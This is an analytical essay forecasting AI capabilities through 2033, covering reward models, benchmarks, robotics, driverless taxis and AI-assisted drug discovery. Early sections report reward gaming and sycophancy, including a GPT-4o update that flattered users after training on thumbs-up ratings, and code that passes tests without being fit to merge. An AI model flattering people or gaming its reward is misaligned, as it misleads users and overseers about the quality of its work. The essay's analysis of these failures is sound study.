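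When answers can be checked automatically, reinforcement learning can reward a right answer however the model reached it, so the model can find methods that nobody showed it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning, and that the gains were striking where answers were easy to verify. Whether a question has a single right answer seems to matter more than its subject. Some questions about ancient history have one, for example, although most of a historian's work does not. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the leading score rose from about 5% to about 25% in the first ten months of 2025.

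### When the reward is an opinion

Suppose a lawyer, rather than the program, marks a million attempts at legal memos. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the marking would cost $50 million and take 250 years of working time (author's arithmetic). Some results also take too long to appear. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply.

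Developers reduce the cost by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score $s$ so that

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

The main model then trains on these scores, which cost almost nothing to produce. But inconsistency in people's judgments carries over into the scores. If graders are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time but costs five times as much (author's arithmetic). Extra votes don't help with mistakes that graders share, such as favoring long or confident answers.

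Shared preferences also let the model raise its score without getting better. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its real quality and a surface appeal unrelated to quality. If both vary equally, about half of the highest-scoring answers' advantage comes from quality. If appeal has three times the variance of quality, only about a quarter does (author's arithmetic, assuming bell-shaped distributions). Training can make this worse, because appeal may be easier to increase than accuracy.

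This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automatic checks have a similar weakness because AI-written code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge. But developers can add a missing test more easily than they can change what graders like.

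### Marking schemes, AI graders and transfer

A detailed marking scheme can replace one vague opinion with many narrow questions. Two lawyers who disagree about whether a memo is good will usually agree about whether it names the right statute and states the filing deadline. An AI grader can answer many such questions cheaply.

OpenAI used marking schemes to grade a new internal benchmark of everyday tasks, such as planning meals or hunting for an apartment. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that the company surveyed about 4,000 people on what they wanted an AI assistant to do. About 100 users then wrote the tasks, the personal background the model would receive and the marking schemes. These users had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial-planning task, for example, was expected to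 have worked with a financial adviser for several years. Companies also train their models on evaluations like this, so a marking scheme can become a reward in training.

A marking scheme covers only what its writer thought of, so a model can learn to satisfy ten listed requirements and still miss an eleventh that any experienced colleague would have noticed. AI graders also make mistakes. AI Evaluation (2026), a newsletter on testing methods, reports growing evidence that some apparent plateaus on benchmarks come from errors by AI graders. If a grader misjudges 10% of answers, whether right or wrong, even a perfect model scores 90%. With the same grader, a model that cuts its failures fivefold, from 5% to 1%, appears to stall because its score rises only from 86% to 89% (author's arithmetic).

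Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other work. A model that has learned to plan and catch its own mistakes in programming could do the same when writing a business report. Outsiders can't easily test this because companies train models on many kinds of tasks at once. If a model's reports improve, the cause could be its training on mathematics or the thousands of reports that the developer paid experts to mark. The cause affects how widely models could improve by 2033, because transfer would improve their work in every profession at little extra cost, whereas a company would have to buy marked examples one profession at a time.

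### METR's judgement tasks

The two judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, are both relevant to AI research. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The philosophical test also matters for training, because an AI grader has to judge whether an argument is good. If it does this worse than a person, a developer who replaces human graders with AI gets a cheaper but less accurate reward. METR (2026) had also tested conceptual reasoning in September, when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release. One of its five tasks used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. A test with such a dataset is cheap to run because a program can compare the model's ratings with those in the dataset, but the dataset's ratings are still opinions.

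The result on evaluation design may be less decisive than it sounds. If the staff judged ten designs and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 30 designs, the limit would be about 10% (author's arithmetic). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

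However, the models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings are consistent with the lack of useful designs if the bar is lower than what METR's staff would use. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

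### Office, computer and everyday work

AI scores on short, well-specified tasks have risen quickly, even where people do the marking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3% on the everyday-task benchmark. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra averaged 80%. It scored above that average on the three examples HeadTopics lists: 93.1% for finding a kindergarten after a move, 98% for organising volunteers before a flood and 90.4% for planning a diabetic parent's meals.

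*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), an earlier OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks from paid work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in 38.8% of comparisons and that GPT-5.2, released four months later, did so in 70.9%.

The next table compares these gains, in log-odds, with those on three benchmarks that a program marks. The last column is the author's arithmetic.

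| Benchmark | Who or what marks it | Change in score | Period | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Program | 24.5% to 72.6% | About a year | 2.1 |
| Cybench (security tasks) | Program | 35% to 82% | About a year | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Program | 71.7% to 80.9% | About a year | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's everyday tasks | Marking schemes written by users | 49.3% to 80% | 9 months | 1.4 |
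| GDPval (office tasks) | Professionals | 38.8% to 70.9% | 4 months | 1.3 |

Scores on the two benchmarks that rely on human opinion rose at least as fast as scores on the others. This is only weak evidence about the underlying pace, because scores rise more steeply on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard than on one whose tasks vary widely in difficulty. OpenAI also designed both human-judged benchmarks and reported its own models' scores. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves quickly only on work that a program can check.

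Larger projects have been much harder. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and games. Half had taken people more than about 11 hours. In October 2025, the best agent delivered work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects. At about the same time, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the experts in nearly half of the comparisons. The 2.5% figure is a year old, and current models can probably do much better.

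Part of this gap comes from how the benchmarks count success. A GDPval task supplies the relevant files and asks for a limited piece of work, and AI's output can tie with a person's despite some flaws. A client rejects a whole project if one essential part is missing. Suppose each project has ten requirements and AI meets each with a probability of 93%, independently of the others. AI would score 93% on a test that gives credit for each requirement, but would fully complete only 48% of the projects. If the probability rose to 98%, the test score would rise by five points, while the share of projects completed would rise by 34 points, to 82% (author's arithmetic).

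Company claims don't establish how much AI models have improved at harder work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 claims gains in computer use and long professional work over Claude Opus 5, but states that the model is far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

### Persuasion

AI has already overtaken experts at persuasion, a skill that seems to depend on human judgement. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

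No program can read a speech and certify that it will persuade someone, so the finding is a good counterexample to the claim that people keep their lead over AI wherever work cannot be marked automatically. But persuasion differs from most professional work because success is defined by the listener's reaction. An argument that wins over a listener has succeeded as persuasion even if it is wrong, while wrong legal advice has failed even if it pleases a grader. Researchers can also see within minutes whether someone has donated or changed their mind. A company's new strategy may take years to show results, and even then nobody knows how another strategy would have done.

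The study weakens the case that AI will generally lag in work with people. It suggests instead that AI should improve most slowly where results take years to appear, or where people's immediate reactions predict them poorly.

### A lower level or a lower rate

AI could be worse at judgement tasks than at software only because it started further behind, or also because it is improving more slowly. Both explanations can fit today's measurements yet imply very different capabilities in 2033.

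For example, suppose AI's 50% horizon on judgement tasks was one hour in November 2026, compared with 40 hours on software. The table extends both horizons to the end of 2033. The one-hour figure is hypothetical, and the author calculated all the results.

| | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon at end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7 months | 131 hours | about 180,000 hours |
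| Judgement tasks, lower level only | 7 months | 3.3 hours | about 4,500 hours |
| Judgement tasks, lower level and lower rate | 24 months | 1.4 hours | about 12 hours |

In the middle row, judgement tasks stay about three years behind software, and by 2033 AI can take on projects that would take a person over two years. In the bottom row, the lag grows to almost eight years. AI reached 12 hours on software tasks in February 2026, but reaches 12 hours on judgement tasks only at the end of 2033.

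The two rows for judgement tasks differ by a factor of nearly 400 in 2033, but only by a factor of 2.3 after one year. METR's margin of error for a single model has been as wide as thirteenfold even on software tasks, where programs check the results. Researchers would probably need several years of repeated measurements, or much more precise ones, to tell the two cases apart.

The available evidence suggests that AI is worse at short tasks that cannot be checked automatically, but not that it is improving at them more slowly, since scores on GDPval and the everyday benchmark have risen about as fast as scores on checkable tasks. The evidence is less encouraging for reliable work in real settings. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time has grown slowly, though the length it can complete 50% of the time has grown much faster.

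The way AI is tested probably makes it look better at professional work than it is. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring restricts the form of answers, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Marking schemes have some of the same effect. Naam calls the result a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks. Researchers therefore know least about progress on open-ended tasks that require judgement, which is where progress is most likely to be slow.

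### A slow path to 2033

On a slow path, AI graders remain worse than people at judging difficult work, and skills from programming and mathematics transfer only weakly. Companies have to pay experts to write marking schemes for each profession, starting with those where the market is large enough to repay the cost. The horizon on judgement tasks then follows the bottom row of the table and reaches about 12 hours at the end of 2033.

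Short errands and routine documents would still be close to solved. If the log-odds on OpenAI's everyday tasks rose at only a quarter of their recent pace, the score would reach about 99% by the end of 2033 (author's arithmetic, assuming no marking errors). AI would complete about half of the judgement tasks that take a professional a day and a half. People would still write most of the briefs and would have to check the work to find the half that had gone wrong.

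How much time AI saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, checking AI's version takes $c$ hours, and the person does the task from scratch if that version is wrong. If AI is right with probability $p$ and the checker always notices mistakes, the expected time is $c+(1-p)T$, so using AI saves time only when $p>c/T$. For a four-hour report that takes one hour to check, AI has to be right more than 25% of the time, and a success rate of 50% cuts the average time to three hours. If checking takes three hours because the reader has to go back to every source, AI has to be right more than 75% of the time, and a success rate of 50% raises the average to five hours (author's arithmetic).

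The slow path would therefore be slowest in work that takes nearly as long to check as to do, such as assessing whether a company is worth buying. A copywriter who can see at a glance whether a slogan works would benefit from the same models much earlier.

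## Robots and self-driving vehicles

Many people who expect rapid AI progress still expect robots to lag behind software. Murphy and colleagues analysed the reasons LEAP's panelists gave for their forecasts and found that the panelists agreed on robotics more than on any other limitation. One panelist predicted the rapid scenario for most domains but only the moderate one for robots. A roboticist on the panel thought sensors and communication delays would slow robots down no matter how good the AI controlling them became.

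### What the scenarios assume

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, AI scored 2 both for handling objects and for acting independently in natural surroundings. The table shows what the OECD's four paths assume about both abilities in 2030. The last two columns extend trends in AI's 50% time horizon and in how long a car can drive without human intervention.

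| Path | Both robot scores | What robots can do | Simulated robot-arm tasks | Driving without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 2 | Simple tasks in tightly controlled places | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Slows | 2 | Harder tasks, mostly in laboratories and warehouses | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Continues | 3 | Some complex tasks outside factories, including among people | 2 days | 1 day |
| Accelerates | 4 | Complex tasks in many industries, but usually worse than people unless built for the job | Over a month | 1 day |

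Even on the fastest path, robots stay below human level in 2030, while AI reaches 5 on all seven other abilities. Driving also improves much less than the simulated tasks. The underlying trend starts at 93 minutes and doubles every 20 months, so it reaches about 12 hours after five years (author's arithmetic). The table's "1 day" therefore appears to be rounded up.

LEAP's scenarios cover factories as well as cars and household robots. In the slow-progress scenario, factory robots do precise, repetitive work such as moving silicon wafers. In the moderate one, they switch between tasks without much reprogramming, and in the rapid one, they can do everything the most dexterous factory workers do. In *AI 2027*, AI systems start filling factories with new robots only in 2028, after overtaking human researchers.

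### Driverless taxis

LEAP asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in cars with Level 4 autonomy, which need no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions. In May 2025, Alphabet's Waymo was the only company offering such trips in the US. It had reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April, or about 36,000 a day. Murphy and colleagues estimated the whole market at 13.6 million trips a day, which puts the driverless share at 0.27%.

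| Group | Median for 2027 | Median for 2030 | Implied doubling time to 2027 | Implied doubling time, 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 5.5 months | 24 months |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 9 months | 18 months |
| General public | 5% | 12% | 6 months | 29 months |

The author calculated the doubling times from April 2025 to the middle of each year. All three groups expected growth to be very fast at first and much slower afterwards. In a market of the same size, driverless services would need about 2.7 million paid rides a week in November 2026 to be on the experts' path, and about 1.1 million to be on the superforecasters' path (author's arithmetic).

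The panelists mostly disagreed about whether Waymo could repeat its success in new places. Optimists pointed to its growth and to studies showing that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Sceptics thought every new city would need its own adjustments, sometimes down to single intersections, so the service would grow by a steady number of cities rather than by doubling. They also noted that the first cities had little or no snow. Companies need to drive on icy roads to get better at it, but doing so is risky.

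Serving 20% of the 2025 market would take about 113,000 cars, less than three weeks' output for a manufacturer that builds two million a year (author's arithmetic). This assumes 24 rides per car per day, based on one panelist's estimate that Waymo has 1,500 cars. The number of cars would therefore be a serious limit only if each one needed expensive special equipment. The harder problem is making the service work cheaply in enough cities.

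### Promises and the measured rate

Elon Musk and others have a long history of missed predictions about self-driving cars. Electric Cars Report (2017) describes a forecast by the think tank RethinkX that the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, and that 60% of them would be self-driving electric cars in ride services. To reach that share, about 26 million cars, by the end of 2030, a fleet of 1,500 in mid-2025 would have to double every 4.7 months (author's arithmetic).

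The bank UBS expected the robotaxi market to reach $2 trillion by 2030 and fares to fall by more than 80%, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber, Lyft Fares Predicted to Fall 80% by 2030* (2019). In 2025, a LEAP panelist reported that Waymo rides still cost 30 to 40% more than Uber and Lyft rides.

Newer forecasts are much more cautious. S&P Global Mobility predicted in 2023 that autonomous driving would not be widespread for another decade. Goldman Sachs expects around 2.5% of new cars sold worldwide in 2030 to have Level 4 autonomy. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the US, and attributes the slow expansion to the cost of software, infrastructure and scaling up. Another LEAP panelist said that self-driving had seemed much closer than it actually was "at every point in the past."

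METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured how quickly Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, was improving. The system works on many more roads than Waymo's but needs a person to supervise it. The driving time between human interventions doubled about every 20 months, while time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. METR warns that the data are noisy, but the gap between the rates is large.

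If the time Tesla's system drives without intervention keeps doubling every 20 months from 93 minutes in mid-2025, it will reach about 50 hours at the end of 2033. Someone who drives an hour a day for ten years without a crash has driven about 3,650 hours. At the same rate, the system would first go that long without intervention around 2044 (author's arithmetic). This comparison understates how well the system drives, because drivers often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. It still shows why a car can seem to drive well on every trip its owner takes but not be ready to drive unsupervised.

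Waymo avoided much of this problem by limiting where its cars drive. Its service therefore shows that driverless cars can be safe in selected areas, but not that they will soon be able to drive anywhere. LEAP's moderate scenario requires cars that can drive anywhere by the end of 2030.

### Why small failure rates matter

A household job involves many separate actions, such as opening a door, grasping a cup and putting it down. If each action fails with probability $q$ and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing $n$ actions is

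$$P=(1-q)^n$$

The table assumes that failures are independent.

| Failures per action | 20-action job | 200-action job | 2,000-action job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

A robot that succeeds at 99% of its actions looks impressive in a short video but fails most jobs that take 200 actions. Cutting its failures from 1 in 100 actions to 1 in 10,000 means halving the failure rate 6.6 times. At Tesla's pace of one halving every 20 months, that would take 11 years. It would take a little over three years if failures halved every six months, which is how often the OECD's simulated robot-arm tasks double in length (author's arithmetic).

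Robots can also complete longer jobs by correcting their mistakes. If a robot notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its failure rate falls from 1 in 100 actions to 1 in 1,000, and its success rate on a 200-action job rises from 13% to 82%. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that leading general-purpose systems struggle to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Robots also can't undo some physical errors, such as breaking a glass, whereas a programming agent can restore an old version of a file.

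A robot that completes 98% of its jobs may still not be safe enough. If a million robots each did one job a day, failed 2% of the time, and injured someone in one out of every hundred failures, they would cause about 200 injuries a day (author's arithmetic). A company might accept that success rate for a robot working behind a fence, but not for one in a kitchen with small children.

Such low failure rates also take a long time to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or 500 hours at one minute each (author's arithmetic). The test would also need many different homes and objects, because a robot that succeeds 30,000 times in one kitchen could still fail often in another. For the same reason, a robot's success rate in its developer's laboratory is weak evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar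 home.

### Data, simulators and hardware

The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed blamed slow progress in robotics partly on a shortage of data. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, but people had little reason to record the forces and movements involved in tasks such as emptying a dishwasher. Developers have to collect most of this data themselves, often by having people steer robots through a task.

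A thousand robots that each record eight hours a day for 300 days would produce 2.4 million hours of recordings a year. One person would need about 12 billion hours, or 5,000 times as many, to read the 240 trillion tokens in the Common Crawl web archive (author's arithmetic). This is only a rough indication of the gap, because an hour of reading and an hour of robot work don't contain the same amount of useful information.

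Simulators can produce far more practice at little cost, because thousands of virtual robots can work at once without breaking anything. But a simulator only approximates friction, soft materials and worn parts, and a robot trained in one can learn to rely on its inaccuracies. If a robot fails once in 1,000 actions in simulation and once in 100 in a real home, its success rate on a 200-action job drops from 82% to 13%. Hobbs and colleagues assume a similar gap on their slow path, where AI handles long physical tasks in simulation but struggles to do them in real places. Their trend for robot arms comes entirely from simulated tasks, so robots will probably become useful in homes later than it suggests.

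Hardware slows both the training and the deployment of robots. A developer can copy a better model to a million computers in a day, but each robot needs motors, sensors and batteries, and its joints and grippers wear out. Physical experiments also take time. A robot needs minutes to try loading a dishwasher, however many chips the developer owns, so faster AI research would shorten only part of the work.

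### The case for faster progress

METR's comparison may make progress in physical work look slower than it is. METR measured only Tesla's system in everyday use, and the other figures came from benchmarks, whose tasks are usually easier than real ones. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks has also grown slowly. Driving could therefore be improving slowly mainly because it demands high reliability in real conditions. If so, robots that are useful despite occasional mistakes, such as parcel sorters, could improve much faster than self-driving cars.

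AI was far behind at operating computers by sight but has caught up quickly. In March 2025 its time horizon for this work was about 50 times shorter than for software or mathematics. The OSWorld benchmark paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The best OSWorld score then nearly tripled in about a year. Robots may have similar weaknesses that better vision models could fix quickly, although a missed grasp, unlike a missed click, can break something.

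Companies could also buy much more data. If people steered robots for $20 an hour, 2.4 million hours of recordings would cost about $48 million in wages. A hundred times as much data would cost $4.8 billion, about a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026 (author's arithmetic). The robots would cost extra, but companies that expected large profits could afford them. Working robots would then supply more data, as optimistic LEAP panelists expect driverless cars to do. Making more robots would also lower the cost of each one.

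### Capability and numbers in 2033

The next table shows how much the rate of improvement matters for household robots. The author calculated all the results from a hypothetical starting point in which a robot fails once in 100 actions in unfamiliar homes in November 2026.

| Time for failures to halve | Failures per action at end of 2033 | Success on a 200-action job |
|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1 in 440 | 63% |
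| 20 months | 1 in 1,900 | 90% |
| 12 months | 1 in 13,600 | 98.5% |
| 6 months | 1 in 1.8 million | over 99.9% |

On a slow path, failures halve every 40 months, and household robots in 2033 still resemble those in LEAP's slow scenario for 2030. They can load a dishwasher in a familiar kitchen but sometimes need a person's help. Robots do much more in warehouses and factories, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Cars drive themselves in more cities but still can't go everywhere. The median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that driverless cars would provide more than 4% of ride-hailing trips in 2030. If that 4% share doubled to 8% by 2033, about 45,000 cars could provide the trips at Waymo's 2025 rate (author's arithmetic).

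On a fast path, failures halve at least once a year, and robots can do most routine housework in unfamiliar homes before 2033. If the driverless share of ride-hailing trips kept growing after 2030 at the rate forecast for 2027 to 2030, it would reach about 57% in 2033 on the experts' median forecast and 32% on the superforecasters' (author's arithmetic). Both figures depend on prices, local rules and resistance from drivers as well as on how well the cars drive.

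Household robots would still be uncommon for some years after they became capable of housework. If American homes had a million of them at the end of 2030 and the number doubled every year, there would be eight million at the end of 2033, enough for about 6% of the country's roughly 130 million households (author's arithmetic). If few homes had robots in 2033, that would therefore not show that robots still couldn't do housework. Tests in unfamiliar homes, run by someone other than the manufacturer, would be better evidence.

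## Biology and medicine

AI can speed up thinking in biology more easily than it can speed up experiments, because cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover or get worse. Medical progress by 2033 therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than running experiments.

The best-known fast forecast is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei imagined, including preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Shimabukuro (2026) notes that Amodei allowed for delays from animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials. Amodei was also very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

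The five to ten years start only once Nobel-level "powerful AI" exists, which Anthropic expected by early 2027. If it arrived in January 2027, biology would make about 70 years of progress by the end of 2033. Each year of delay would reduce that total by about nine years (author's arithmetic).

LEAP's rapid scenario for 2030 includes cancer cures made for individual patients, but its panelists expected AI to contribute far less to the drugs on the market by then. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts forecast the share of US sales of recently approved drugs that would come from drugs discovered with AI. Their median forecast was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. Superforecasters gave similar figures for 2027 and 2030 but 45% for 2040, making this one of the few questions on which they expected more from AI than the experts did. The US approves about 50 new drugs a year and the question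 covers roughly two years of approvals, so 5% corresponds to about five drugs with average sales (author's arithmetic).

Some industry forecasts sound much bolder but are easier to meet. BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* (2023) reported a forecast that within ten years over half of approved drugs would involve AI. A drug could count even if its manufacturer used AI only in the factory.

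### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists design molecules that act on it until they have a candidate worth developing. After safety tests in animals, the candidate enters trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in larger groups.

The table's clinical durations come from the biotechnology trade association BIO, which analysed 6,151 successful moves between phases from 2011 to 2020. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) puts the usual time from target to candidate at three to four years. The one year for animal and other laboratory safety tests is the author's assumption, because most research on drug timelines covers the clinical stages (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020).

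| Step | Usual time | With design ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 3.5 years | 0.35 years |
| Laboratory safety tests | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory approval | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Total | 15 years | 11.9 years |

Making design ten times faster would cut just over three years, or 21%, from the path from target to drug. The clinical stages and approval alone average 10.5 years, longer than the ten years often quoted for the whole path. If the whole path took ten years, with the same proportions, the saving would be about two years. Even if design took no time, a drug would arrive only 1.3 times as fast (all author's arithmetic).

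The table overstates how much AI can help, because chemists spend much of the design stage making molecules and testing them in cells. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took 18 months to get from a target to rentosertib, its candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. That is about two years faster than usual, which saves 13% of the time the whole path takes.

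At these speeds, a drug whose design began in November 2026 would enter Phase I in early 2028 and finish Phase II in early 2034. To be approved by the end of 2033, it would have to complete all three phases in less than four and a half years, under half the usual time (author's arithmetic). The delay affects more than adoption, because nobody knows whether the drug works until the trials end.

### Fewer failures

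Better drug candidates could matter more than faster design, because most candidates fail. BIO found that 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I were eventually approved. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) put the figure at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Companies now need about 15 candidates entering Phase I for each approval, up from 13 (author's arithmetic).

Designing better molecules addresses only part of this problem. In proceedings published by the National Academies, Alexandra Snyder of Generate Biomedicines describes a drug's chance of success as the product of the probabilities of having the right target, the right medicine for that target and the right patients. If the three were equal, each would be about 43%, since 0.43 cubed is 0.079. Perfect molecules would then raise the success rate only to about 18% (author's arithmetic).

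Drugs found with AI have done well in Phase I. A 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group, which Murphy and colleagues cite, found that 24 such molecules had completed this phase, 80 to 90% of them successfully. Historical averages range from about 40% to 65%. If 21 of the 24 succeeded, the true rate could still be as low as 68% (95% interval, author's arithmetic), so the advantage may be small. A safe molecule aimed at the wrong target will still fail in later trials, which cost more.

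The Phase II evidence is less clear. The same study found a success rate of about 40%, comparable to the industry average. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives 45% for companies built around AI and 29% for the whole industry, based on limited data. Whether AI appears to help therefore depends largely on which industry average is used. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, said in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few have completed late-stage development.

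The next table shows the effect that success rates of 85% in Phase I and 45% in Phase II would have if they continued. It compares them with rates of 52.5% for Phase I, the middle of the historical range, and 29% for Phase II, and assumes that success rates in later stages stay as they are now. The results are the author's calculations.

| Change | Target to approval | Approvals per 100 candidates in Phase I |
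|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 8 |
| Design ten times faster | 11.9 years | 8 |
| Trials twice as fast | 10.4 years | 8 |
| Higher success in Phases I and II | 15 years | 20 |
| All of these | 7.3 years | 20 |

If success rates were higher, a company with ten drug candidates would have an 89% chance of at least one approval instead of 56%, assuming the candidates succeed or fail independently. Each drug would take just as long to reach patients, but they would be less likely to have to wait for another 15-year attempt.

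No drug discovered with AI had full US approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision expected in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. LEAP's question counts only drugs that probably needed AI developed after 2022. A drug approved in early 2027 after an average-length development would have entered Phase I in 2016, so a strict reading of the question would probably exclude zasocitinib.

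Rentosertib is a better test, because AI both identified its target and designed the molecule. In its Phase IIa trial, lung function improved more at higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients. A Phase III trial with 320 patients began in autumn 2026 and should run until the end of 2029. Even a good result couldn't show that AI finds better drugs on average, because it would be only one success.

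### AI in the laboratory

AI's knowledge of biology doesn't automatically make people better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Of those helped by mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments.

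The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so they don't show that AI made anyone worse. They are also compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate (author's arithmetic). The trial is good evidence that those models did not make most beginners competent at laboratory work. It provides little evidence about newer models, or about experienced biologists, who already have the practical skills and may gain more from advice.

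AI agents have made more progress at searching existing data. Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system, which the company calls ART. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found over 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed that two genes in viruses that infect bacteria were beside short, repeated pieces of DNA, an arrangement that resembles the CRISPR system used in gene editing.

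Anthropic says Claude's search would have taken an expert weeks or months. But its scientists don't yet know what the CRISPR-like system does, and other researchers have not formally reviewed the results. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the findings were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

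Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published the work but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre said Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

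Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the training data. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently repeated an important step of a research group's work, but if Mestre's suspicion is right, the case is much weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries. Either way, the search took 21 hours, but finding out what the enzymes do will require many more experiments.

Automated laboratories could do some of those experiments. One that ran 168 hours a week instead of 40 could complete about four times as many routine steps (author's arithmetic), but a cell culture that takes two weeks to grow would still take two weeks. The difficulties that household robots usually face matter less here because a laboratory can standardise its containers and equipment. At Anthropic's biology lab, people still carry out every experiment, although Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment.

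### How the slow steps could shorten

Amodei's tenfold speed-up could come from putting ten times as many drug candidates through trials at once, even if each drug took as long as it does now. After the same initial wait, patients would get ten times as many new treatments each year. The obstacle is cost. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, so ten times as many would cost $1.4 trillion. With the higher success rates in the table, four times as many trials would yield the same number of treatments, at about $560 billion (author's arithmetic). Companies would also have to find enough patients for the trials. A survey reported in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggests that the number of new development programmes will rise by only a little over 10% in three to five years.

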